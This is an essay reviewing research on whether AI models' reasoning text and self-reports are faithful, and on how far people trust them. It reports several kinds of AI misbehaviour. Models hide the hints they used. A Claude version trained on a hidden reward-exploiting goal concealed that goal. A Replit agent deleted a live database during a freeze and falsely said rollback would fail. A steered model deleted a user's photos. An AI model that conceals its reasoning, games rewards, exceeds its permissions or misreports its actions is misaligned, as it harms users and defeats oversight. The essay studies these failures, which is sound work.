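Most users read a model's answer but not its reasoning, and the two often differ. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, took 10,506 cases where a model had given the wrong answer suggested by a hint, and searched both the reasoning and the answer for words connected with that hint.

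| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning text leaves it out | 0.5% | 11.8% |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which acknowledged the most hints in the other comparison, fell into the top right-hand box 92.5 per cent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in none of its 819 answers.

The table supports the practical point that people who read only a model's answer will miss most of the evidence that a hint influenced it. Young's title suggests that the models also know about the influence and don't mention it, but I don't think the table shows that. An answer is much shorter than the reasoning before it and leaves most things out. The search also counted words such as "professor", "source" and "pattern", which can appear in reasoning text without any admission that the hint had an effect. Some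 of these models would also have picked the same wrong answer without a hint, in which case there was no influence to report.

Closed commercial models show a similar spread. In a test on medical questions, *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) reports that Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini followed a hint towards a wrong answer between 74 and 85 per cent of the time. Claude mentioned the hint in 51 per cent of the cases where it was wrong, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did.

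Reasoning text is sometimes unfaithful even in ordinary use, when the question contains no planted hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a study in which Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of questions, such as whether X is greater than Y and whether Y is greater than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both and gave an argument each time. At least one of the two arguments can't be what determined the model's answer.

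Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that researchers have been too quick to call reasoning text unfaithful because it omits a hint. A network does so much computation in parallel that a few paragraphs can't describe all of it. When they let models produce more text, the models mentioned the hint more often, up to 90 per cent of the time in some settings. They also found that a hint can change the answer through the reasoning text even when the text doesn't mention it.

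A student's homework shows how that could happen. A friend tells her that the answer is C, so she looks for an argument for C, finds a good one and writes it down. Her argument is real and it did lead her to write C, but she hasn't told us why she looked for it. That omission hardly matters to somebody who wants to check the argument, but it matters a great deal to somebody who wants to know what she would have said without the friend. Questions about a chatbot's intentions are usually of the second kind, so I think the omission is serious even if "unfaithful" is too strong a word for it.

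*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies that found reasoning text more trustworthy when the model needs it to solve the problem. If a problem takes twenty steps and the model can do only a few at once, it has to work through the rest in writing, where we can read them. On an easy question, the model may settle on its answer early and keep writing. Planted hints make hard questions easy, which may partly explain why results from tests that use them look so bad.

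Young reports, however, that when Chen and colleagues trained models in settings that rewarded exploiting a hint, the models learned to exploit it but mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time. A coding agent rewarded in training for passing tests by any means could similarly learn to exploit shortcuts and rarely mention them.

### How it did the task

Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, and traced the activity that produced the answer. The model used two parallel paths, one that estimated the total and one that computed the last digit exactly, and combined the results to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it instead described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

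Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic for itself. Nothing in its training made its explanations match its method. This evidence supports the earlier causal redundancy argument, since the model would have talked about carrying the 1 whatever method it had used.

Like chatbots, people can be wrong about their own methods. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which people confidently explained their own behaviour but missed its real causes. Few of us could say how we recognise a face. Still, we know roughly where people's accounts of themselves are unreliable, and we expect someone who has just done a sum on paper to be able to tell us how they did it.

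The tracing also showed that the model sometimes described work it hadn't done. When it needed the square root of 0.64, it first worked out the square root of 64, as its written steps implied. But when it needed the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done the calculation, and the researchers found no sign of one. In another trial, they suggested to the model that the final answer was 4. It worked backwards from 4 to an intermediate value of 0.8, then presented the steps as though it had calculated 0.8 first.

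This evidence consists of a few examples from one small model, and Anthropic says that its method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short questions. The model could therefore have calculated the cosine without the method detecting it. The addition example is more secure, because the researchers found the paths that produced the answer. It shows that a model can get the right answer and fluently describe a method it didn't use, but not how often this happens.

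### What is going on inside it now

Researchers can test a model's reports about its present state by putting a known state into the network and asking the model about it, which psychologists can't easily do with people. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with several versions of Claude. To find the pattern of activity for "bread", for example, he recorded the network's activity when somebody asked it about bread and subtracted the average activity for other words. He then told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" into it, added the pattern to its activity, and asked whether it noticed anything.

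He counted a trial as a success only if the model reported detecting a thought before it wrote the concept's name, and then named the right concept. If the name had come first, the model could have inferred from its own words that something was making it talk about bread. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials with the best settings. In 100 trials with nothing injected, it never reported detecting anything.

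This is the best answer so far to the causal redundancy argument as it applies to reports of this kind. The model received the same text in both conditions, so its training on human writing can't by itself explain why it said yes in one and no in the other. To check that the injections didn't simply make the model say yes to everything, Lindsey also asked it unrelated questions whose right answer was no. The injections didn't change its answers.

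The success rate is low, though. In one failure, Lindsey injected "ocean" and the model denied noticing anything, but added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The successful reports described in detail how the thought felt, and Lindsey warns that the model may have made up all of those details.

The results were much weaker when nobody had told the model about the experiment. Asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 said yes 20 per cent of the time with nothing injected and 42 per cent with an injection. A yes therefore roughly doubles the odds that something unusual is going on, and we learn far less from it than from the friend who says she is tired. Only two of the 50 replies after an injection contained any hint of the injected concept.

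Another of Lindsey's experiments comes about as close as this research has to testing a report of an intention. He inserted the word "bread" into a conversation where it made no sense, as if Opus 4.1 had just said it, and then asked the model whether it had meant to. The model normally said that it was an accident. If he had also added the pattern for "bread" to its activity before that point, it tended to accept the word as intended and explain why it had said it. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its earlier activity, not just on how odd the word looked. But the result also means that a model can sincerely claim to have meant a word that somebody else inserted.

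#### Noticing something without knowing what

Other researchers have since repeated the main experiment on models they could examine freely. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two large models. At the most favourable point in the network, Qwen3-235B reported an injection 54 per cent of the time and Llama 3.1 405B 32 per cent, and neither reported one when nothing had been injected. They identified the concept correctly at most 14 per cent of the time. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses at the concept, 3,542 were "apple".

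If the model could identify the content of its own activity, we would expect its wrong guesses to be near misses, such as "cake" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model can detect that something is odd but then guesses what it is. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of human introspection. A chatbot's report that it notices something unusual therefore deserves more credit than its description of what it noticed.

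Even the first part needs careful interpretation, because some of Qwen's yeses clearly came from the injection's general effect on its answers. With one of the better settings, Qwen also answered yes 29 per cent of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16 per cent of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered yes more often to the real question, so the general effect doesn't explain the whole result.

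In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested whether models detect the injection itself or just an unusual situation. They added trials in which they left the network alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often classed these trials as injections too. The models still couldn't tell the two apart when given "somebody changed the text" as a separate option. A general signal that something is unusual would explain this, and it wouldn't require the model to represent its own thoughts.

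In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten positions in a text and asked models which one. This made the task harder to pass by detecting only that something had changed. Three models picked the right position between 44 and 66 per cent of the time on average, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The researchers also found a small group of components that controlled whether a model reported a change, and another that controlled which position it named. When they redirected the second group's attention to another position, the models tended to report that position instead.

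So the reports depend on whether something is present inside the model and where it is. The scores overstate the models' general accuracy, because Zou and colleagues tested each model on the 300 concepts it had located best in earlier trials. When nothing was injected, Llama 3.1 8B correctly said so only 63 per cent of the time.

#### Training a model to deny things

Training can suppress true self-reports as well as produce false ones. Developers often teach chatbots to say that they have no thoughts or feelings, and these denials may be just as uninformative as the enthusiasm that Shevlin warns about. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) provides some evidence from Google's Gemma 3 27B. When researchers removed the internal direction that makes the model refuse requests, its detection rate for injections rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while its false alarm rate rose from zero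 to 7.3 per cent. The original model could apparently have reported many more injections than it did.

The same paper found that the ability appears during post-training. Before post-training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not there was one. In another model, whose developers had published versions from each stage of training, learning to copy good responses wasn't enough to produce the ability. It appeared when the developers trained the model to prefer better responses over worse ones. Neither model had been deliberately taught to notice injections.

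The wording of the question can change the result almost as much as training. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 75.2 per cent without a background document, but 37.9 per cent with one that gave it relevant information about introspection. The information helped a Qwen model.

#### A state that changes behaviour and goes unreported

The most troubling result comes from *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026). Ferrara took a pattern of activity that other researchers had extracted by comparing texts about pain with texts about fear, sadness and other unpleasant things. He added it to three models while they worked on neutral tasks, then asked them what had changed. Qwen2.5-32B named pain in none of 2,880 trials. Without an add-on that the earlier researchers had made to stop it denying feelings, it reported all 17,640 times that nothing had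 changed.

The state strongly affected what the model did. Given a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, the model deleted the photographs in 80 to 83 per cent of trials with the pain pattern and 16 to 29 per cent with the sadness pattern.

"Pain" may be the wrong name for the state. The pattern made one model's writing self-critical, with words such as "guilty" and "ashamed", but never produced a word for physical pain. A model might therefore have good reason not to call the state pain, but that wouldn't explain why it reported no change at all. The information was still present when the model began its report, because a simple probe could tell pain from sadness at that point with at least 98 per cent accuracy. After some extra training, two smaller models learned to report the state perfectly on new tasks.

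Ferrara's models are small and rather old, and the larger Claude models did better in Lindsey's experiments, so we can't assume that current chatbots would fail in the same way. The finding still rules out an assumption people often make about each other, that anyone in a state strong enough to change their behavior would notice something if asked.

A chatbot can also be right about itself without examining its own internal states. When it correctly says that it is a language model, it does so because its developers taught it to. Some models can apparently guess their "temperature", a setting that controls how randomly they choose words. *In-Context Neurofeedback* describes an experiment by Song and colleagues, who found that such guesses followed the style of the text the model had just written, not the actual setting. Anybody who read the text could have made the same guess. Reports like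 these are good enough for many purposes, but they give us no reason to trust the chatbot's judgement over our own.

### What it tends to do

Felix Binder and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than an outsider can. They trained one model to predict how it would respond in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model to predict the first model's responses from records of its behaviour. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the first model's predictions were more accurate. Since the second model had the same behavioural evidence, the first presumably had some information that wasn't in the records.

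Singh and colleagues point out that it could have done this by privately running through the situation and seeing the result. A man may work out what he would order in a restaurant in the same way, by imagining the menu. That might not be introspection in the strict sense, but it would still give us a good reason to ask him rather than his neighbour.

A 2025 experiment by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues is stronger evidence that models can report accurately on themselves. They trained models to weigh the factors in a choice by randomly chosen amounts, as a buyer might care twice as much about a flat's price as about its size. The models could then report these weights fairly accurately. Since the weights were random, the models can't have learned them from human writing, which is the only source of their self-reports according to the causal redundancy argument. In similar work, Jan Betley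 and colleagues trained models to make risky decisions, and the models described themselves as inclined to take risks. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) adds that further training can improve this ability.

Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) tested a different kind of self-knowledge, whether models have privileged access to their own sense of grammar, and got a negative result. They asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities each model gave the sentences when predicting text. If a model had privileged access, its answers should have matched its own probabilities better than another model's, but they didn't once the researchers accounted for how similar the models were to each other.

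These results are compatible. Plunkett and colleagues gave their models a new tendency unlike anything in the training text. Song, Hu and Mahowald asked about grammar, where models trained on similar text will mostly agree, and where a model can answer well by recalling what people say about grammar. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) raises a further concern that applies even to the positive results, that a model's report can be accurate without depending on the state it describes. Plunkett and colleagues' models, for instance, may have learned a fact about themselves during training and repeated it later without checking anything at the time, in which case their reports would become wrong if the tendency changed.

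A chatbot may also not report a tendency even when it can. Anthropic trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting biases in the software that scored its answers. When researchers asked about the goal, the model tended not to reveal it, although they could find traces of it in the model's internal activity.

### What it is going to do

The self-prediction experiments mostly concern brief responses. None tested whether a model did what it had said it would do during a long task, so they provide little evidence about whether a coding agent will leave the tests unchanged after saying it will.

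Unlike a description, a chatbot's stated plan can help make itself true. Once a chatbot has written "I'll check the figures before I finish", that sentence is part of the text it continues, and text that begins this way usually goes on to include the check. The plan may therefore be accurate even if the model hadn't settled on anything beforehand. People use written lists in a similar way. The effect lasts only while the plan remains in the text, so if a chatbot with no lasting memory promises never to make a mistake again, the promise has no effect on tomorrow's conversation.

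The accuracy of a chatbot's report about itself also depends on how broad the claim is. Chatbots' general answers to personality questionnaires predicted their behaviour badly, while Binder's models predicted their own behaviour in specific situations better, after being trained to do so. A user would therefore learn more by asking an agent what it would do if a particular test failed than by asking whether it is reliable, and would learn more still by making a test fail and watching what the agent does.

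### How much a report is worth

I would give the most weight to reasoning text on problems that the model could not have solved without it, because we can check those steps and the model had to use them. An admission in reasoning text is also good evidence, since a model is unlikely to write that it is relying on a leaked answer if it isn't. If the reasoning text doesn't mention a hint, that is very weak evidence that a model like Claude 3.7 Sonnet didn't use one, but fairly strong evidence for a model that acknowledges nine hints in ten. Most users don't know which kind of model they are using.

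A chatbot's reports of its specific tendencies can contain real information, particularly about something the model learned in training that human writing would not have supplied. Its account of how it carried out a task internally is much weaker evidence, because it tends to be the account a person would give.

Reports of present states vary the most in accuracy. "I don't know this person" can be informative, because it depends on whether the model recognises the name. "I notice something odd" is informative in some models under laboratory conditions, but the details that follow usually aren't, and "nothing has changed" is almost uninformative. If a model detects one in five of the changes researchers inject into its internal state and never gives a false alarm, its denial lowers the probability of a change only from 50 to 44 per cent. An agent's statement that it didn't mean any harm is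 also a report about an internal state, and nobody has shown that such statements are more reliable than the others.

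## Do people trust those reports too much?

In early January 2026, Newsweek reported that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had apologised for generating a sexual image of young girls. CNBC reported that Grok was fixing the lapse. xAI had announced neither an apology nor a fix. In *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI*, Ball (2026) traces the mistake to Reuters, which asked xAI for comment and got its stock reply, "legacy media lies". The Reuters journalists also saw a post that Grok had written after a user asked it for a "heartfelt apology". The post expressed deep regret and said xAI was reviewing the matter. The journalists apparently took it for a fuller company statement, and other outlets adapted their story.

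According to Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026), another user asked Grok for "a defiant non-apology", and it wrote a post dismissing the image as "just pixels". Since Grok would produce either post on request, neither was evidence of what xAI was doing about the problem. X, the social network where Grok was posting the images, did limit image generation to paying users on 8 January and later tightened the rules again (The New York Times, 2026), but anyone who had expected this because of the apology was right only by luck.

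Techdirt blames the journalists for treating a chatbot as a person, but they may simply have been mistaken about who wrote the post. Ball suggests that they were expecting an official statement and saw something that looked like one, on an account that looked official. The headlines don't show which mistake they made. *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* quotes CNBC's report that Grok "said" it was urgently fixing the issue. The reporter could have thought that the chatbot knew what was happening or that a press officer had typed the words. Looking at the user's request would have corrected either mistake.

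A lawsuit from February 2026 is a clearer case of believing a chatbot about itself. Lawyers for the publishers Hachette and Cengage accused Google of training its chatbot Gemini on copyrighted books. As evidence, they cited Gemini's statement that its training data included the text of a novel by N. K. Jemisin. A novelist accused of copying a book would know whether she had read it, but Ball argues that Gemini can't know what it was trained on, because a model has no access to its training data once training is over. That may go slightly too far, since Claude 3.5 Haiku's "I don't know" did depend on whether it recognised a name. But a model could recognise a novel from reviews and summaries alone, so long exact quotations from the book would be much better evidence than Gemini's statement.

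Believing a coding agent can cause more immediate harm. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from the company Replit when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes. According to Fortune (2025), the agent told Lemkin that the rollback function, which restores an earlier version, would not work. He later recovered the data himself. The agent may have made up its answer or may have lacked information about what the function could do. It also reported that it had panicked, as a person might after such a mistake, so the causal redundancy argument applies here too.

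These cases show that people sometimes over-trust a chatbot, meaning they rely on it more than its accuracy warrants. They can't show how common this is, because a chatbot's accurate reports about itself seldom make the news. To estimate that, researchers have to measure both how much people rely on a chatbot and how often it is right.

### More confident than the model

Users don't normally see the probability a model assigns to its answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared this probability with how confident people were in the answer after reading the model's explanation. The 301 participants saw questions that GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o had answered, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

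People overestimated the models' accuracy. They also became more confident when the explanation was longer, even though the answers were no better.

Steyvers calls the difference between the model's confidence and people's the calibration gap. In a UC Irvine announcement (2025), he distinguishes it from the discrimination gap, which concerns how well people and models can tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a chatbot gets 70 per cent of questions right, and a user gives every answer a 70 per cent chance of being right. Her view of the chatbot is accurate overall, but it doesn't help her decide which answers to believe.

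The overconfidence may be smaller in everyday use than in this experiment. The researchers chose questions that covered a wide range of the models' confidence, so GPT-3.5 got only 55 per cent of its questions right and PaLM 2 got 50 per cent. Participants who expected a chatbot's usual performance would have been too confident about these questions. The effect of length is harder to explain by the choice of questions, because people responded to length even though it had no bearing on whether the answer was right.

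Freire and colleagues describe an experiment by Shaw and Nave in which accurate advice from an AI system improved people's answers, but faulty advice made their answers less accurate than those of people who had no AI to consult. Consulting the system also made people more confident, even when it led them to a wrong answer. The experiment didn't test whether a humanlike manner contributed to these effects.

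### What people see in reasoning text

Even if reasoning text were always faithful, readers would still have to work out which parts of it mattered. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether readers can do this.

Researchers took reasoning texts that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 had written while solving easy school maths problems. They deleted one sentence at a time and had the model write a later sentence again. If the new version meant something different, the deleted sentence had influenced the later one. They then showed 80 people with university degrees a series of these texts, with four sentences marked in each, and asked which one had influenced the later sentence. As a hint, participants could see how the later sentence began in the new version.

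Participants chose correctly 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. Nobody scored above 48 per cent, and neither a scientific background nor spending longer on a question helped. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants agreed, the popular choice was right only 40 per cent of the time.

However, the average combines very different scores of 37.8 per cent on texts by DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9 per cent on texts by Qwen3. People apparently had some insight into DeepSeek-R1's text, but they would have done better on Qwen3's by guessing. Something about the Qwen3 questions must have led them to choose the wrong sentences.

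In one of the researchers' examples, a model has to work out how many metres James runs in a week if he runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. Participants had to say which earlier sentence influenced the model's sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," although the sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 metres, seems the more obvious choice. Without the "step by step" sentence, the model starts planning what to find first and doesn't state the distance yet. Deleting the restatement doesn't have this effect, presumably because the model can still read the distance in the original question.

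So "influence" in this test means an effect on what the model writes next, which is different from supplying a fact the model uses. A reader who thinks the 60 metres came from the problem is right in the ordinary sense. The experiment shows that people can't predict how a model would respond to a change in its reasoning text, which is a concern for anyone who monitors models by reading that text. It doesn't show that people can't follow the argument in the text, and the researchers didn't ask how much people trusted the text.

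### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

To judge whether an answer is right, a user mainly needs to follow the argument. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether several kinds of explanation help users judge answers. They recruited people who had finished high school and gave them problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Most participants could understand the vocabulary but couldn't solve the problems. Each person judged eight AI answers, four of them wrong, and earned money for every correct judgement.

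The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer. The others also saw the model's reasoning text, a summary of that text, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
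| Reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning text | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

In the paper's table, people who saw the reasoning text accepted many more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones, so it seems to have helped them tell the two apart. This doesn't support the abstract's description of reasoning text as persuasive but not informative, on the grounds that it makes people accept more answers whether or not they are correct. That description better fits the one-sided argument, since people who saw it accepted more answers of both kinds.

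Palod and colleagues call the last column "false trust", and it is highest for people who saw no explanation. They suggest that these participants knew too little to judge an answer without one. That is probably true, but it implies that the explanations gave the other groups useful information. On problems participants said they couldn't solve, 46.7 per cent of judgements were correct without an explanation and 58.9 per cent with the reasoning text.

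The study is also too small to support firm conclusions about wrong answers. Each group judged only about 100 of them, so the two-sided explanation's advantage of roughly 7 points over no explanation could easily be due to chance. The 15-point increase in right answers accepted with the reasoning text is less likely to be due to chance, but 25 people per group is too few to be confident of that.

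The study's strongest evidence of misplaced trust comes from another question, about whether the explanation had helped people understand how the model reached its answer. People said yes 56.5 per cent of the time for the reasoning text and 83 per cent of the time for the one-sided argument. Yet the one-sided argument had no connection with that process, because a different model had written it afterwards, knowing only the problem and the answer. Palod and colleagues cite a similar result by Sharma and others, who found that when people saw only one kind of explanation, they trusted responses with unfaithful explanations as much as those with genuine ones.

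When participants found the reasoning text helpful, they accepted 86.7 per cent of the answers, and only 55.8 per cent of their judgements were correct. When they didn't find it helpful, they accepted 35.6 per cent, and 66.7 per cent of their judgements were correct. Feeling that you understand an answer may therefore be a poor reason to accept it. But participants rated the explanation after judging the answer, so some may have called it helpful because they had already accepted the answer.

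### When people know more than the machine

A larger experiment tested whether reasoning text leads people to neglect things they know and the AI doesn't. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people played hiring managers and predicted which invented candidates would be hired. At first they saw the same ratings as the AI, for each candidate's education and experience. Later they also saw a rating for personality fit, which mattered more than either of the others. The researchers told them that the AI couldn't see this rating.

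Participants made their own decision, saw the AI's recommendation, and then made a final decision. In the later rounds, final decisions agreed with the AI 77.3 per cent of the time among people who saw no reasoning, 81.3 per cent among those who saw brief reasoning, and 81.7 per cent among those who saw extensive reasoning. Showing reasoning of either length therefore shifted about one decision in 25 towards the AI's recommendation, even though people knew the AI was missing the most important fact.

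The researchers conclude that seeing the reasoning made people use less of their own knowledge. Among people who saw no reasoning, accuracy rose by 18.2 percentage points once they could see personality fit. It rose by 16.2 points among those who saw brief reasoning and by 15.0 points among those who saw extensive reasoning. Some of this difference has another explanation. In the early rounds, when people knew no more than the AI, seeing its reasoning had made them slightly more accurate, so they had less room to improve. The increase in agreement is better evidence of over-trust, but it is modest.

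This result is compatible with the table in Palod and colleagues' study. Reasoning text can help people judge an argument when they have nothing else to go on, but it can also distract them from asking what the argument leaves out. For example, someone who uses a chatbot to choose between two job applicants may find its reasoning sound and forget that the chatbot hasn't met either applicant.

### Does crediting a machine with a mind cause the trust?

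Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) write in *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* that people who assume a chatbot has mental states are more likely to rely on it too much. Their study can't confirm this because its users were simulated. Evidence from real people suggests that whether they rely on a chatbot too much depends on which mental states they attribute to it.

Colombatto and colleagues asked 410 Americans 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw advice supposedly from ChatGPT, and they could then change their answer. Before or after this task, they rated ChatGPT's capacity for consciousness and for 20 other mental states.

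People who ascribed more intelligence to ChatGPT took its advice more often, while those who ascribed more experience to it, such as happiness and fear, took it slightly less often. Ascribing consciousness had a very weak negative correlation with taking advice (−0.10), and there was strong evidence against a positive correlation. When asked directly, though, people who ascribed more consciousness said they trusted ChatGPT's advice more in general. A survey without the advice task would have suggested that people who believe ChatGPT is conscious rely on it more.

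These are only correlations. Thinking that ChatGPT is intelligent may make people take its advice, but people who have had good advice from it may also conclude that it is intelligent. Enthusiasm for technology may also lead people both to think ChatGPT is intelligent and to take its advice.

The study also measured how much participants trusted the advice, not whether they trusted it too much. The advice actually came from people who had done the task earlier, and it was right 62.5 per cent of the time. Participants were right 62.7 per cent of the time before they saw it. When the advice disagreed with them, they switched 58 per cent of the time and, on average, ended up no more or less accurate than before. They also had reason to expect better advice from ChatGPT, because the real system would probably have known the populations better than most people do.

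To learn what causes trust, researchers have to change what people think of the machine. Colombatto and colleagues cite experiments in which people trusted self-driving cars more when the cars had a name, a gender and a voice, none of which affected how well the cars drove. Humanlike features can therefore increase trust, but they might do so without making anyone think the car has a mind. For example, people could take a pleasant voice as a sign that the manufacturer had been careful with the rest of the car.

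Chen and colleagues' videos provide more direct evidence. The companion video raised people's ratings of language models' mental capacities but didn't make them accept more answers overall. The machine video didn't change the ratings, but it made people less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves. So people's views about the machine's mind and their reliance on its answers could change largely independently.

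Beliefs about competence therefore seem to matter more than beliefs about feelings, at least for factual advice. This could be different for a chatbot's reports about itself. Someone who assumes that a chatbot has privileged access to its own states, as a person does, will tend to believe what it reports about them. The publishers' lawyers appear to have done this with Gemini. None of these experiments tested whether people who credit a chatbot with a mind are more likely to believe what it says about itself.

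### Remedies that researchers have tested

One remedy is to make a chatbot's wording match its internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues had models begin their explanations with language that expressed low, medium or high confidence. When this language matched the model's internal probability, people's estimates came closer to that probability, and people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

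This depends on the developer using the internal probability. Asking the model how sure it is would be easier, but Palod and colleagues cite work by Xiong and others showing that models often overstate their confidence, particularly on specialised subjects. In an older experiment by Zhang and others, displaying an AI system's confidence scores made people's trust more appropriate, but their decisions were no more accurate. If a system is 70 per cent sure of each of ten answers, people still don't know which three are likely to be wrong.

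In Palod and colleagues' experiment, participants who saw arguments both for and against an answer were the least likely to accept wrong answers. But they also accepted fewer right answers than people who saw the reasoning text (67.7 against 75 per cent). That trade-off may be acceptable for a medical question but not for a recipe. Someone should repeat the test with far more people before developers build products around this approach.

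Explanations do not reliably reduce excessive trust. Kim and others found that explanations increased people's reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on incorrect answers. The result for inconsistencies fits the effect of Chen and colleagues' machine video, which seems to have made people more alert to contradictions.

Bo and others tested several ways of getting people to rely on language models appropriately. The methods reduced reliance on bad advice but did not make reliance more appropriate overall. A warning that the chatbot is often wrong can have this effect. It can make users more suspicious of every answer without improving their judgement, so they reject some good answers along with the bad ones.

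Another approach is to limit the damage a false report can do. After the deletion, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the company had automatically separated its development databases from the live ones, improved the rollback system and begun work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. These measures help even if people misjudge the agent's honesty, because an agent can't delete a live database it can't reach.

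### Too little trust

People also reject correct answers from machines. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, participants who saw only the answer rejected about four in ten of the correct ones, even though a wrong judgement cost them money. Those who also saw the reasoning text rejected a quarter. Because participants accepted too many wrong answers but also rejected too many correct ones, it would be misleading to say simply that they trusted the AI too much.

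*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with AI systems. On some questions, the human players agreed on an answer, then saw suggestions from two AI teammates and decided whether to change it. They failed to adopt a correct suggestion in 3.9 per cent of cases and abandoned a correct answer for a wrong suggestion in 1.7 per cent. By this measure, the experts more often trusted the machines too little than too much.

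The teams made many of these mistakes when the machines disagreed with each other. If one AI teammate repeated the team's own wrong answer, the team failed to adopt a correct suggestion 64.5 per cent of the time. This counts as too little trust in the machine that was right, but it also involves too much trust in the one that agreed with the team. When the humans and the AI disagreed, choosing the answer by the model's stated confidence worked hardly better than chance.

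The same players made the opposite mistake when they let the machines act alone. On other questions, an AI teammate could press the buzzer and answer without asking anyone, and a wrong answer could lose the team points. One teammate answered "Willy Wonka" with 90 per cent confidence after hearing only the start of a question whose answer was Christ. Teams could mute an AI teammate, and doing so raised the scores of eight of the nine teams. But 73 per cent of the time, teams muted the machine later than would have been best, often after it had already lost them points.

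This difference matters when people use coding agents. A programmer who inspects each suggestion can reject it, though she may reject some good ones. When she lets the agent work alone, she is judging its reliability in advance.

Some of the quiz results are encouraging. When an explanation pointed to specific clues in the question, teams were 12 per cent more likely to give up a wrong answer. Their error rate also fell from 28 to 18 per cent over successive rounds. But chatbot users often don't find out as quickly as quiz players whether they were right. In Colombatto and colleagues' experiment, people who received more accurate advice didn't take it noticeably more often, and people took advice at least as often in the second half of the task as in the first.

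The quiz teams worked with systems built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which answered 30 to 80 per cent of the questions correctly. Current models are much better at factual questions, so a player who stayed just as suspicious would now reject more correct suggestions.

People can also be too suspicious of what chatbots say about themselves. Lemkin concluded from his experience that all AIs "lie", and told Fortune that he should have challenged what the agent told him. The agent was wrong that a rollback wouldn't work, but it had correctly reported that it deleted the database. Both claims mattered to him, and he could check them by looking at the database and trying the rollback.
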